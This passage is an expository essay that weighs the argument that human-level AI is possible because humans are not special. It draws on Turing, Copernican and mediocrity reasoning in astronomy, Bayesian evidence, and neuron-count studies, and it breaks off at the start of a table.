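# The argument that human-level AI is possible because humans are not special, and why it is weak evidence

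## What the argument says and where it comes from

The anti-anthropocentric argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible because human intelligence is not special enough to be the only general intelligence there could be. AGI here means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The argument's supporters say that to think otherwise is anthropocentric, because it puts humans at the centre of things without a reason. No single author coined the argument's name or first set it out. It appears in books, interviews and online debates, often in a sentence or two within a discussion of something else.

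Whether AGI is possible is easily confused with how much this argument should raise anyone's confidence that it is. A poor argument can have a true conclusion, and this one would be no better or worse if AGI already existed.

### The premises

People who use the argument usually leave parts of it unspoken. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon. Brains produce it, by processes that obey the same laws as everything else.
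2. Nothing known makes humans the only possible case of general intelligence.
3. So an artificial case of general intelligence is possible.

Premise 1 would be false if an immaterial soul did the thinking. For anyone who accepts that brains do it, the first problem is premise 2, which is only about what we currently know. A barrier could exist without anyone knowing about it.

Getting from premise 2 to the conclusion requires a rule for what to assume when we lack knowledge. The usual rule is the principle of mediocrity, also called the Copernican principle, under which we assume that what we observe about ourselves is typical until there is evidence otherwise. On that assumption, humans are one general intelligence among many that could exist. But this doesn't establish that a general intelligence could be artificial. If general intelligence had evolved on a thousand other planets but could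 never be built on any planet, humans would be typical and the conclusion would still be false.

Someone can also doubt that humans are unique without knowing what a builder would need to copy. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) challenges what it calls a "uniqueness premise" for human intelligence, but it treats the fundamental question as whether some special ingredient enabled the human mind to invent quantum mechanics. If such an ingredient exists, a machine might have it too, but someone would first have to find it, deliberately or by accident.

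### "General" and "possible"

If an AGI is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then AGI is the same thing as human-level AI. This definition requires range as well as skill, so a chess program that beats every human does not qualify. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) requires both breadth across domains and depth within them, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. Some writers object to equating AGI with human-level AI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that "humans are not general intelligences", so a truly general machine would differ from a human-level one. If so, the argument would lose its only known example of general intelligence. Defining "general" by the range of tasks humans can do avoids this dispute, but gives the word a more modest meaning.

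"Possible" causes more trouble, because it has at least three strengths:

- AGI is *physically possible* if the laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone could build it.
- It is *buildable* if human engineers could make it with resources they could actually obtain.
- It is *reachable by current methods* if engineers could get it by extending the training methods in use today.

Whatever current methods can reach, engineers can build, and whatever engineers can build, physics allows. The implications do not run the other way.

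Suppose a speaker on a conference panel says that the brain is a physical object and that no law of nature reserves thought for neurons. The speaker continues, "So it's possible, and if it's possible we can build it," and a minute later is discussing how many more chips and how much more data the job will take. The first remark is about physical possibility. The second also assumes that humans have the knowledge, time and materials to build it. The discussion of chips and data further assumes that one family of methods, training large neural networks on ever more data, will reach AGI rather than stall short of it. The speaker has offered no new evidence for these added assumptions, and the shift is hard to notice because the speaker keeps relying on the same word, "possible".

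Careful writers keep the strengths of the claim separate. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper about runaway machine intelligence, says that "we may or may not have enough intelligence" to design an AI that could set off such a process. That is a doubt about what humans can build, not about what physics allows. The third strength came up separately in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed leading researchers. According to Briefly's summary of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A researcher could have given that answer while being quite sure that AGI was physically possible, and even that somebody would build it. AI has advanced a lot since then, and the figure is no guide to what the same people would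 say today.

### Copernicus and Darwin

The argument gets much of its appeal from a story about the history of science. In the usual telling, Nicolaus Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe in 1543, Charles Darwin later showed that humans are not separate from other living things, and each time people learned that they had thought too highly of themselves. Sigmund Freud called these discoveries "narcissistic wounds" to human self-importance and added a third, the discovery that the conscious self does not govern the mind. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, adds AI as the fourth.

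The Copernican part of the story is mostly wrong. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, found that writers before Copernicus did not think of the centre of the universe as a place of honour. In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter falls towards the centre, so the centre is the bottom, where the coarsest matter collects. Dante put hell there, with Satan frozen in ice at the midpoint. Giovanni Pico, in the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, called the Earth "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Copernicus wrote that God had framed the system of the universe "for our sake", and the Copernicans thought they were promoting the Earth by setting it among the heavenly bodies.

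The case for a moving Earth rested on astronomers' measurements, not on a rule against human vanity. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Terence Tao*, that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits, predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the old Earth-centred one. Johannes Kepler made it the more accurate of the two by working through Tycho Brahe's observations and replacing the circles with ellipses. Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* also credits the theory's eventual acceptance to the later work of Brahe, Kepler, Galileo and Newton. The principle that humans are not special can still be sound, but this history is weak support for the claim that modesty about humans is a reliable guide to truth.

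Darwin is a better precursor of the argument because he wrote about minds. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined an ape assessing its own abilities. The ape would admit that it could form an artful plan to plunder a garden and could use stones to fight or break open nuts, but that it could not conceive of making a stone into a tool, much less do metaphysics or mathematics. Darwin called the gap between the lowest human mind and the highest animal mind "immense", but concluded that the difference was "one of degree and not of kind".

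This supports premise 1 because it gives human intelligence an ordinary ancestry. It also somewhat weakens the idea that humans have a faculty with no counterpart elsewhere. But Darwin's scale, which runs from ape to human, includes only animals produced by the same process of descent, so it doesn't cover machines.

### Turing's replies of 1950

Alan Turing brought machines into the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he asked instead whether a digital computer could do well at a game. In the game, an interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players, a human and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then worked through a series of objections, the first two of which are about the special standing of human beings.

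The theological objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing rejected all of this but replied in theological terms. He said the objection would be more convincing if it grouped animals with humans, because the typical living thing differs more from lifeless matter than a human does from other animals. He also argued that the objection limits God's power. God could give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, presumably along with a mutation that improved its brain to match, and "an argument of exactly similar form" applies to machines. People who built such machines would no more be usurping God's power than parents are when they have children. Turing added that people in Galileo's day had quoted Joshua and the Psalms against the Copernican theory, so the comparison between Copernicus and thinking machines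 is at least as old as Turing's paper.

The second objection, which Turing called "Heads in the Sand", is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. Turing explained this objection in the same way that people who use the anti-anthropocentric argument still do. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is "in some subtle way superior" to everything else, and that they would like it best if this superiority were necessary, because then humanity could not lose it. He thought the feeling was likely to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do. Turing thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting, and said that consolation would be more appropriate and might be found in the transmigration of souls.

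Both replies are good, but they only rebut two reasons for believing that machines cannot think, which does not give us a good reason to believe that they can. Turing seems to have seen this clearly. After arguing that God could give a machine a soul, Turing added that the rest of the paper would discuss whether the circumstances were suitable. The case made there is different and draws on the mathematics of computation, in particular the result that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to another.

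The paper also separates a weaker sense of "possible" from a stronger one. Turing first asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. He later forecast that in about fifty years people would build computers, with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, that played so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He called this forecast a belief and asked readers to distinguish proved facts from conjectures.

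Turing also replied to people who were sure that a machine could never be kind, learn from experience or do something really new. He attributed their certainty to careless induction. They had seen thousands of machines, all clumsy and built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. Turing argued that to generalise safely, one has to examine a very large part of space and time. Otherwise one may repeat the mistake of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. His warning applies equally to someone who has seen one kind of general intelligence and draws conclusions about all the others.

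### How people put it now

A short modern version appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. Under the heading *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, the answer begins, "It seems unlikely, and not especially relevant." According to the page, brains are "enormously complicated machines", and our ignorance of some of their parts does not mean that those parts "run on magic" or that humans could never build anything similar.

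That is correct, since not knowing how the brain works doesn't prove that nobody can build a machine equal to it. But it doesn't prove that somebody can, and a reader who thinks it does has confused what is physically possible with what people can build. The same page has a separate argument that does not depend on humans being ordinary. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, found winning moves in a very different way from Kasparov, so a machine might do the work of a mind without copying one. This evidence covers only chess, but it is of a more useful kind because it comes from an actual machine.

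Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that human-level cognition is not hard to create, because evolution produced it without foresight. That claim about difficulty needs evidence beyond what would show that human-level AI is possible.

Some people reverse the anti-anthropocentric argument, starting from what machines can do and concluding that humans are not special. Tao told Patel that we are going through "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution", having once put human intelligence at the centre and now finding very different types of intelligence with different strengths and weaknesses. Cambria and colleagues argue in the same direction, citing the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. Each direction may be reasonable by itself. But anyone who learns from AlphaGo that humans are not special, and then offers that lesson as a further reason to expect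 capable machines, is counting the same evidence twice.

The premise can also support scepticism about a singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* argues that if human intelligence is "nothing special", just one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, there is no reason to expect runaway improvement when machines pass it.

### What makes evidence weak

To call the argument weak evidence is to make a claim that arithmetic can express. Start with the *prior*, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. It is convenient to write it as odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after the evidence, the posterior odds:

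posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think a neighbour is equally likely to be at home or out, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Then you see their car in the drive. The car is there 90% of the time when they are in and 30% of the time when they are out, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The odds that they are at home become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Now suppose you can't see the drive, only the porch light, which runs on a timer. The light is on 95% of the evenings when the neighbour is in and 90% of the evenings when the neighbour is out. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so your estimate of the probability that the neighbour is home rises from 50% to a little over 51%. The light is weak evidence because this ratio is close to 1. The neighbour may well be at home, but the light gives you very little reason to believe it.

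The evidence for the anti-anthropocentric argument is that human intelligence is natural and that nobody knows of anything that confines general intelligence to humans. How likely this evidence would be if the conclusion were false depends on what "possible" means in the conclusion. Suppose it means that current training methods will eventually produce AGI. If that were false, human intelligence would still be natural, and there would be no particular reason for anyone to have found a barrier that applied to all machines. The evidence is about as likely whether the conclusion is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

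If the conclusion is that AGI is buildable, the ratio is probably somewhat higher, because researchers might have noticed by now an obstacle that would permanently stop engineers. They might also have missed it, if it lay in some feature of the brain that nobody yet understands. As an invented example, if the chance of knowing of no obstacle is 95% when AGI is buildable and 80% when it is not, the ratio is about 1.19, which raises a 50% probability that AGI is buildable to 54%. The argument is strongest when the conclusion is that AGI is physically possible. A law of nature that allowed general intelligence in evolved brains and forbade it in everything else would be strange, and physicists have found no sign of one.

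With the same invented numbers, a person who was already 95% confident because of other evidence would end at about 96%. That person might well be right, but almost all of their confidence would have come from the other evidence.

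## How a principle of mediocrity works, and what one example can show

The principle of mediocrity, on which the anti-anthropocentric argument relies, is based on ordinary reasoning about samples. If you pull a marble without looking from a bag of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, it will probably be red. The reasoning also works in reverse. If you don't know the mixture and the first marble you pull out is red, you should lean towards thinking that red is common. When we apply the principle to humanity, we treat humanity as that first marble.

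The reverse reasoning works only if the draw was random. If the person looked in the bag and picked a red marble on purpose, you learn only that the bag held at least one. So anyone who uses the principle has to be able to say what population humans were drawn from and how we were selected.

### From ordinary stars to ordinary civilisations

Astronomers reasoned this way long before the principle had a name. In the 17th century, James Gregory, Christiaan Huygens and Isaac Newton estimated the distance to Sirius by assuming that the Sun is an average star and calculating how far away the Sun would have to be to look as faint as Sirius. Their estimates were rough because stars differ greatly in true brightness, but they gave astronomers some idea of how far away the stars are.

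Huygens also applied the reasoning he used for Sirius to living things. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) describes his 1698 argument that the Earth is a planet like the others, so the others probably have inhabitants too, along with some clear liquid that serves as water. But while Huygens could see thousands of stars, he knew of only one inhabited planet.

The modern form of the principle comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner wrote in *Science* that we know nothing about other civilisations and have to rely on assumptions. His basic assumption was that whatever looks "unique and peculiar to us" is one case among many and probably an ordinary one.

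Von Hoerner knew that this rested on little evidence. He told Mirjana Gearhart in *von Hoerner on SETI*, almost two decades into the search, that statistics with a single example is possible "if you know the rules". One example gives an estimate of the average, which is the example itself, but no estimate of the error. The assumption that we are average therefore has the best chance of being right, he said, but "we have not the slightest idea of how wrong it is".

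Von Hoerner then used the assumption to reach two opposite conclusions. Generalising from humanity's present state, the galaxy should hold a very large number of civilisations that we could talk to, but generalising from what humanity will probably do next, it should hold none. He expected humans to settle other planets and spread slowly from star to star. By his figures, the galaxy has about a billion habitable planets and most stars are twice as old as the Sun, so some civilisation should have started spreading about four billion years ago and reached the Earth long ago. None has reached us, which suggests that there are no others. He didn't settle on that answer, because civilisations might destroy themselves or stagnate before they spread. Both calculations treat humans as average, but they give different answers because they start from different facts about humans.

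Astronomers still use the principle in SETI, sometimes to argue that a signal is not alien. *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021) started "solely on the assumption that we are not special" and concluded that a candidate signal had not come from a civilisation in the Alpha Centauri system. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), searches for radio beacons, waste heat from huge engineering works around stars and alien objects in the solar system have produced no definite detection. The lack of detections doesn't refute von Hoerner, but after more than sixty years nobody has a second example to check the assumption against.

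### Where it helped and where it misled

The principle has a better record with galaxies. In the 1930s, Edwin Hubble's estimates of the distances to other galaxies made the Milky Way look bigger than other spirals, and possibly the biggest of all. Anyone who trusted the principle would have suspected that the distances were wrong, as they were. Hubble had measured them with Cepheids, stars whose true brightness can be worked out from how quickly they pulsate, and had assumed that the Cepheids in other galaxies were like the ones astronomers had studied nearby. Walter Baade later discovered that there are two populations of stars. The Cepheids Hubble had observed were systematically brighter than the nearer comparison stars, as the American Institute of Physics explains in its history of cosmology, and in the 1950s astronomers doubled his distances. A galaxy twice as far away must be twice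 as wide to look the same size in the sky, so astronomers' estimates of the other galaxies' sizes also doubled, and the Milky Way no longer seemed unusually large.

*The Milky Way is just an average spiral* (Goodwin, Gribbin and Hendry, 1997) compared our galaxy with 15 spirals whose distances astronomers had measured independently, and found it average or slightly small. So assuming that our galaxy was typical led toward the right answer. But Hubble's error was also to assume that things were alike, in his case stars rather than galaxies. A person told only to "assume that things are typical" would not have known which of the two assumptions to give up.

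The same three astronomers then used the principle to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. In *New Determination of the Hubble Parameter Using the Principle of Terrestrial Mediocrity*, they assumed that nearby spiral galaxies are a fair sample of spirals everywhere, and calculated the expansion rate at which distant spirals would have the same average size. They got 50 to 55 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which is fairly close to modern measurements of roughly 67 to 73, but too low. Allan Sandage had earlier got 43 by assuming that a single spiral, M101, was typical. M101 turned out to be one of the largest spirals in our part of the universe, more than twice as wide as the Milky Way.

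Cosmologists made a more serious mistake when they extended the principle from space to time. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state theory. Bondi and Gold based their version on the perfect cosmological principle, that the universe looks the same, on average, from every place and at every time. An expanding universe thins out, so to keep its density constant they had to suppose that new matter appears continually. In 1965 astronomers discovered the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from a hot, dense early period. Under the steady-state theory, there could have been no such period. The universe has changed enormously over time, so we live at a particular stage in its history.

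We could hardly have lived at most other times. The young universe had no carbon and no rocky planets, and in the distant future most stars will have burnt out. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The physicist Brandon Carter wrote in 1973 that our situation need not be central, but is "inevitably privileged to some extent". Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) uses Bondi's case as a warning to people who expect alien civilisations because they think we are nothing special.

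### Typical of what?

Calling humans typical requires choosing a *reference class*, the group we are supposed to be typical of. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, show how much depends on this choice. We are living organisms, intelligent observers and inhabitants of a planet with a particular chemistry, and each description puts us in a different group. The Earth is one of many rocky planets, but it orbits an unusual kind of star, since most stars are smaller and longer-lived than the Sun. Balbi and Lingam point out that calling the Earth typical of planets that resemble it is a tautology.

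In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober try to say when this kind of reasoning is sound, though they apply it to consciousness rather than intelligence. They consider "behaviorally sophisticated" aliens, meaning ones capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and assume that such beings arise at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky. They argue that we should therefore assume the others are conscious too, until we have evidence to the contrary.

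Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this reasoning only under strict conditions. The property must be special, and rarity alone does not make it so. Any particular sequence of five cards dealt from a shuffled pack has a chance of less than one in three hundred million. Yet people would suspect the dealer if they saw the ace, king, queen, jack and ten of spades in that order, but not if they saw an ordinary jumble. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer several accounts of the difference: the special hand wins the game, it strikes people as remarkable, and it has a much shorter description. They think being the only conscious species would resemble the winning hand.

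The principle applies only if we have no good independent reason to think that humans differ from the rest of the reference class in that property. We already know that humans are special among carbon-containing things in being conscious, because the class includes lumps of coal, so we shouldn't start by assuming that humans are typical of it. Schwitzgebel and Pober give another example, in which the property is having ten fingers and the class is everything that weighs between 5 grams and 500 kilograms. Someone who applied the principle without checking for such differences would be surprised that more boulders don't have ten fingers.

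Even with a good property and a good class, the result is only a default, which contrary evidence overrides. They would give up the default if our best theory of consciousness someday implied that we were lucky to have neurons.

The anti-anthropocentric argument has to meet the same conditions for intelligence. General intelligence is probably special enough, but a suitable reference class is hard to find. If the class is all general intelligences, every member is generally intelligent by definition, so we learn nothing about whether any of them could be a machine. If the class is all complicated physical systems, it includes storms, forests and telephone networks, which we know are not generally intelligent, so it fails in the same way as the class of carbon-containing things. A better class might be all systems that process information in the way that matters for intelligence, but nobody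 can say which systems those are without already knowing much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Another difference from the alien case is that Schwitzgebel and Pober assume their aliens exist and behave as we do, and ask whether they also have an inner life. Someone arguing for AGI cannot assume that machines exist which do almost everything humans can do, because the dispute is about whether such machines are possible.

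### Machines that imitate us

Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw their default for a large class of machines, those built to mimic people. Some harmless gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes, which are venomous. Gopher snakes make the noise because of how predators react to it, so a predator that knew this could no longer infer venom from the noise. The designer of a toy that says "hello" likewise copied the sound from people so that a child would hear it as a greeting, and the sound is no evidence that the toy intends to greet anyone.

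They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also mimics, though much more complicated ones. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, and the training process strengthens whatever matches human writing. If the texts had been different, the model's output would have been different, even if the world had been the same. So sentences that are good evidence of consciousness when a person writes them are not good evidence when a model produces them. Anyone who thinks the model is conscious needs another argument, though this doesn't show that the model lacks consciousness. They add that later training can reward correct answers and successful action, which makes a model less of a pure mimic. Their argument will stop applying, they say, if engineers can train models mainly through direct engagement with the world.

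This concern about mimicry applies less to intelligence. An AGI, in the sense used here, is a system that can do certain tasks, and a system that does them is not merely imitating doing them. A proof, for example, can be correct whatever produced it. Schwitzgebel and Pober do not insist that AI systems fall short of roughly human-level behavioural sophistication. Mimicry does matter when someone infers from success on a few tasks that a system can do many others. A person who explains a legal doctrine well can usually apply it to a new case, but a machine that learned the explanation from other people's explanations might not be able to. A good exam answer is therefore weaker evidence of broad ability in the machine than in the person. Testing the machine on new cases addresses this problem.

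### A sample of one

Suppose we accept the principle anyway and treat humanity as a random draw from all the general intelligences that ever exist. Humanity is biological. If AGI is impossible, every general intelligence is biological, so a biological draw was certain. If AGI is possible and common enough that half of all general intelligences are machines, the chance of a biological draw was one half. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of "all are biological". Someone who gave the two hypotheses even odds beforehand should now put the probability that all are biological at 67%.

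So if we were a random draw, the evidence would count against the conclusion of the anti-anthropocentric argument, and it would count more heavily the more machine minds there were. The ratio against the hypothesis that only one general intelligence in a hundred is biological would be 100 to 1.

The same result appears in astrobiology. *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (von Hegner, 2024) argues that it is parochial to suppose that alien life must differ from life on Earth, though many people think it parochial to expect a resemblance. Supposing that other life must be different makes terrestrial life a special case, which the principle forbids. Read this way, the principle supports expecting other minds to be like ours, which run on living brains.

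Defenders of AGI need not worry about the 2 to 1 figure, because the draw was not random. Unless it arrives from elsewhere, the first general intelligence on any planet has to evolve, because nobody is there to build it. Humans are the first on this planet, so the first example we found was bound to be biological, whether or not machines can be intelligent.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a biological example if we are a random draw | Chance if the first intelligence must evolve |
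|---|---|---|
| All general intelligences are biological | 1 | 1 |
| Half are biological | 1/2 | 1 |
| One in a hundred is biological | 1/100 | 1 |

With the right-hand column, every likelihood ratio is 1. It is therefore not evidence for or against AGI that the only general intelligence we started with is a living one.

Balbi and Lingam make the same point about life with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball and it is white, you can reasonably guess that white is common. But suppose you were asleep while someone drew ball after ball, and they woke you at the first white one. You were certain to wake to a white ball as long as the urn held any, so its colour is almost no evidence of the proportion.

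They also worked out how little "almost nothing" is. Let *p* be the probability that life appears on a habitable planet and *N* the number of habitable planets in the galaxy. The chance that life appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which is close to 1 whenever *p* is much larger than 1/*N*. Our existence therefore counts only against values of *p* so small that the galaxy would probably have stayed empty. Balbi and Lingam combined this with three different priors and calculated a minimum for *p* at 95% confidence, taking ten thousand habitable planets as one case. With an optimistic prior the minimum was about 5%, the same as before they took our existence into account. With a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude it was about 1 in 18,000, and with a pessimistic prior it was less than 1 in 100 trillion. The same single fact was compatible with life nearly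 everywhere and with life almost nowhere, and the choice of prior made most of the difference.

Physicists have argued over this kind of reasoning using an example very close to the case of AGI. Hartle and Srednicki imagine two theories. In one, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and in the other, no such beings exist. If each of us were a random draw from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, finding ourselves human would be strong evidence that the Jovians do not exist. They call it absurd to reach that conclusion without looking at Jupiter. They name the mistake the "selection fallacy", which is calculating as though some process had picked us at random when there is no evidence of one. They add that both of them are human, and that nobody would square the probability for that reason. They say that the proper calculation gives the same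 result however many Jovians there are, and that a preference for being typical can enter only through the prior.

By contrast, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, hold that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence against it. But they don't conclude that there are no Jovians either, because a theory that includes Jovians can have a higher prior that makes up for its lower likelihood. For the sake of argument, they weight theories in proportion to the number of observers each implies, and the two effects then cancel. Whether this weighting is right depends on which formal theory of observation selection one accepts. Either way, if the human example counts in favour of machine intelligence, the support has to come from something other than treating humans as a random draw.

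### The defender's reply

A defender of the anti-anthropocentric argument can accept all this and reply that the principle was meant as a starting point, not as evidence. Matter can be arranged in an enormous variety of ways. The claim that only one of them, the human brain, can produce general intelligence is extremely narrow, so it should get a low prior unless something supports it, just as we would doubt without evidence that only one shape of wing can fly.

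The principle of mediocrity is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only humans could be intelligent, but few informed sceptics about AGI think that. They are more likely to think that general intelligence needs a living, evolved brain. That view allows for intelligence in descendants of crows or octopuses, and in creatures on other planets with bodies and chemistries unlike anything on Earth. It excludes machines, but humans would still be typical, so the principle gives no reason to object to it.

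An example with invented numbers shows how little the defender gains. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to "only humans can be generally intelligent", 30% to "other living things can, but machines cannot" and 69% to "machines can". If the defender persuades them to rule out the first possibility, the 69% rises to just under 70%. Almost all their doubt about machines came from the second possibility, which the defender's reply does not address.

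The defender can still ask why the line should fall between living and built things. Schwitzgebel and Pober use a similar thought about aliens: if some are conscious and others are not, we should expect a striking difference between them rather than an arbitrary division. That is reasonable, and it gives the sceptic some reason to explain what life contributes. One possible answer is that brains depend on some feature that cells produce easily and factories cannot. People have to study brains and machines to find out whether such a feature exists.

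### Drawing conclusions from ignorance

The philosopher of science John Norton makes a more basic objection, that we should not turn a lack of information into a probability at all. *Cosmic Confusions* (Norton 2010) distinguishes evidence that is neutral about a claim from evidence against it, and a single probability cannot represent this difference. If we know nothing about a claim and express that by giving it a probability of 1%, we must give its opposite 99%, though we know nothing about that either.

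This leads to what Norton calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Someone assigns a small probability to each of many possibilities out of ignorance, then adds the probabilities up and concludes that one of the possibilities is almost certainly true. Norton's example is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. There is only one way for nothing to exist and infinitely many ways for something to exist, so if every way is equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Van Inwagen himself was unhappy with the argument and asked what was wrong with it. Norton answers that we had no information about any of the possibilities, and adding their probabilities did not create any.

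A popular argument for AGI has the same form. People say there are countless ways to build a mind, and that it would be astonishing if only ours worked. Suppose there are a thousand designs, each with a 1% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is over 99.99%. But the 1% and the assumption of independence both stand in for things we don't know. If all non-living designs lack the same necessary ingredient, they will all fail, however many there are.

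Assigning equal chances out of ignorance also gives different answers depending on how someone lists the options. A person who knows nothing about the matter might give equal chances to "only living things can be generally intelligent" and "machines can be too", which gives a 50% chance that AGI is possible. Someone else who knows equally little might split the first option into "only humans" and "living things in general", give equal chances to all three options, and get 33%. Norton gives the example of a physical constant whose value is unknown. Spreading the chances evenly over the constant gives different probabilities from spreading them evenly over its square.

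Later evidence can make the starting point matter less, as Bayesians often reply, but only if it favours one side. Norton describes someone trying to identify an unknown quantity who arbitrarily starts with a probability of 0.00095 for one value and 0.00005 for another. Evidence then rules out every other value but doesn't favour either of these two. Bayes' rule now gives the first value a probability of 95%. The person looks well informed, but their preference for that value comes entirely from the arbitrary start. The anti-anthropocentric argument is in much the same position if the human example has a likelihood ratio of 1, since considering the example leaves people's confidence unchanged.

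Norton's remedy is a different logic of evidence, in which a claim can have neutral support without its opposite gaining any. He concedes that nobody has worked out a complete version. People making decisions about AI also need an estimate, and "neutral" is hard to act on. It seems fair to keep using probabilities for that purpose, as long as nobody mistakes the starting probability for a finding.

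Defenders of mediocrity also argue that the rule works. Garriga and Vilenkin say that it "simply improves the odds", because if everyone in a class bets on being typical, more of them will win than lose. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) adds that scientists assume they are typical observers every time they interpret an experiment, and that science has done well on that basis. Both points are sound where the answer varies from one observer to another. Most experimenters do get typical results, and most people who bet that their blood type is a common one will win. But whether the laws of nature allow an artificial general intelligence has the same answer for every civilisation, so those that bet on it will either all win or all lose.

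## Whether human intelligence is unusual, and whether it is general

"Human intelligence is not special" is also a factual claim about brains and behaviour, and its truth does not depend on the principle of mediocrity. Biologists and psychologists have tested it for decades. They have found that the human brain follows much the same building rules as other primate brains, but they still disagree about how far human thinking differs from that of other animals. Several AI researchers, who also take a modest view of humans, have concluded that humans do not have general intelligence at all.

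### Counting neurons

The human brain puzzled biologists because it weighs only about 1.5 kg, roughly a third as much as an elephant's. To explain how humans could still be the better thinkers, many used the *encephalization quotient*, an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score between 7 and 8, higher than any other mammal. But the quotient is a poor guide to other animals' intelligence. Capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas, yet gorillas do better in cognitive tests, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). Brain size alone is no better. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, according to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

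The obvious alternative was to compare numbers of neurons, the cells that process information, but nobody had directly counted those in a whole human brain. Textbooks put the number at 100 billion. When Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists in 2007, most believed the number was well established, but none could name the study it came from.

Herculano-Houzel and Lent developed a counting method, the isotropic fractionator, that works even though neurons are packed more tightly in some parts of the brain than in others. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They dye the DNA so that the nuclei glow, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count the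 nuclei in a few small measured samples under a microscope. They then scale the count up to the full volume to get the number of cells. To find what fraction of the cells are neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons.

Herculano-Houzel used this method to work out how brain size grows with the number of neurons in different groups of animals. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. The primate rule, which Herculano-Houzel fitted without any human data, predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg primate brain, and four men's brains had an average of 86 billion. The match is looser in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that is important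 for reasoning and planning, where the rule predicts 25 billion neurons and humans have about 16 billion.

Neuron counts largely explain why elephants are not more intelligent than humans despite having larger brains. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but held about a third as many neurons.

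Whales remained a possible exception to the claim that humans have the most cortical neurons. Earlier researchers, who counted cells in thin slices of tissue, had estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale and over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure, for the pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found only 3.2 billion in a minke whale. They suspect that the earlier estimates relied on too small a sample, at most 215 neurons per brain, from 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. They got their own figure by doubling the count from half of one whale's brain. For the pilot whale, they have only a prediction of about 3 billion.

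| Brain | Mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
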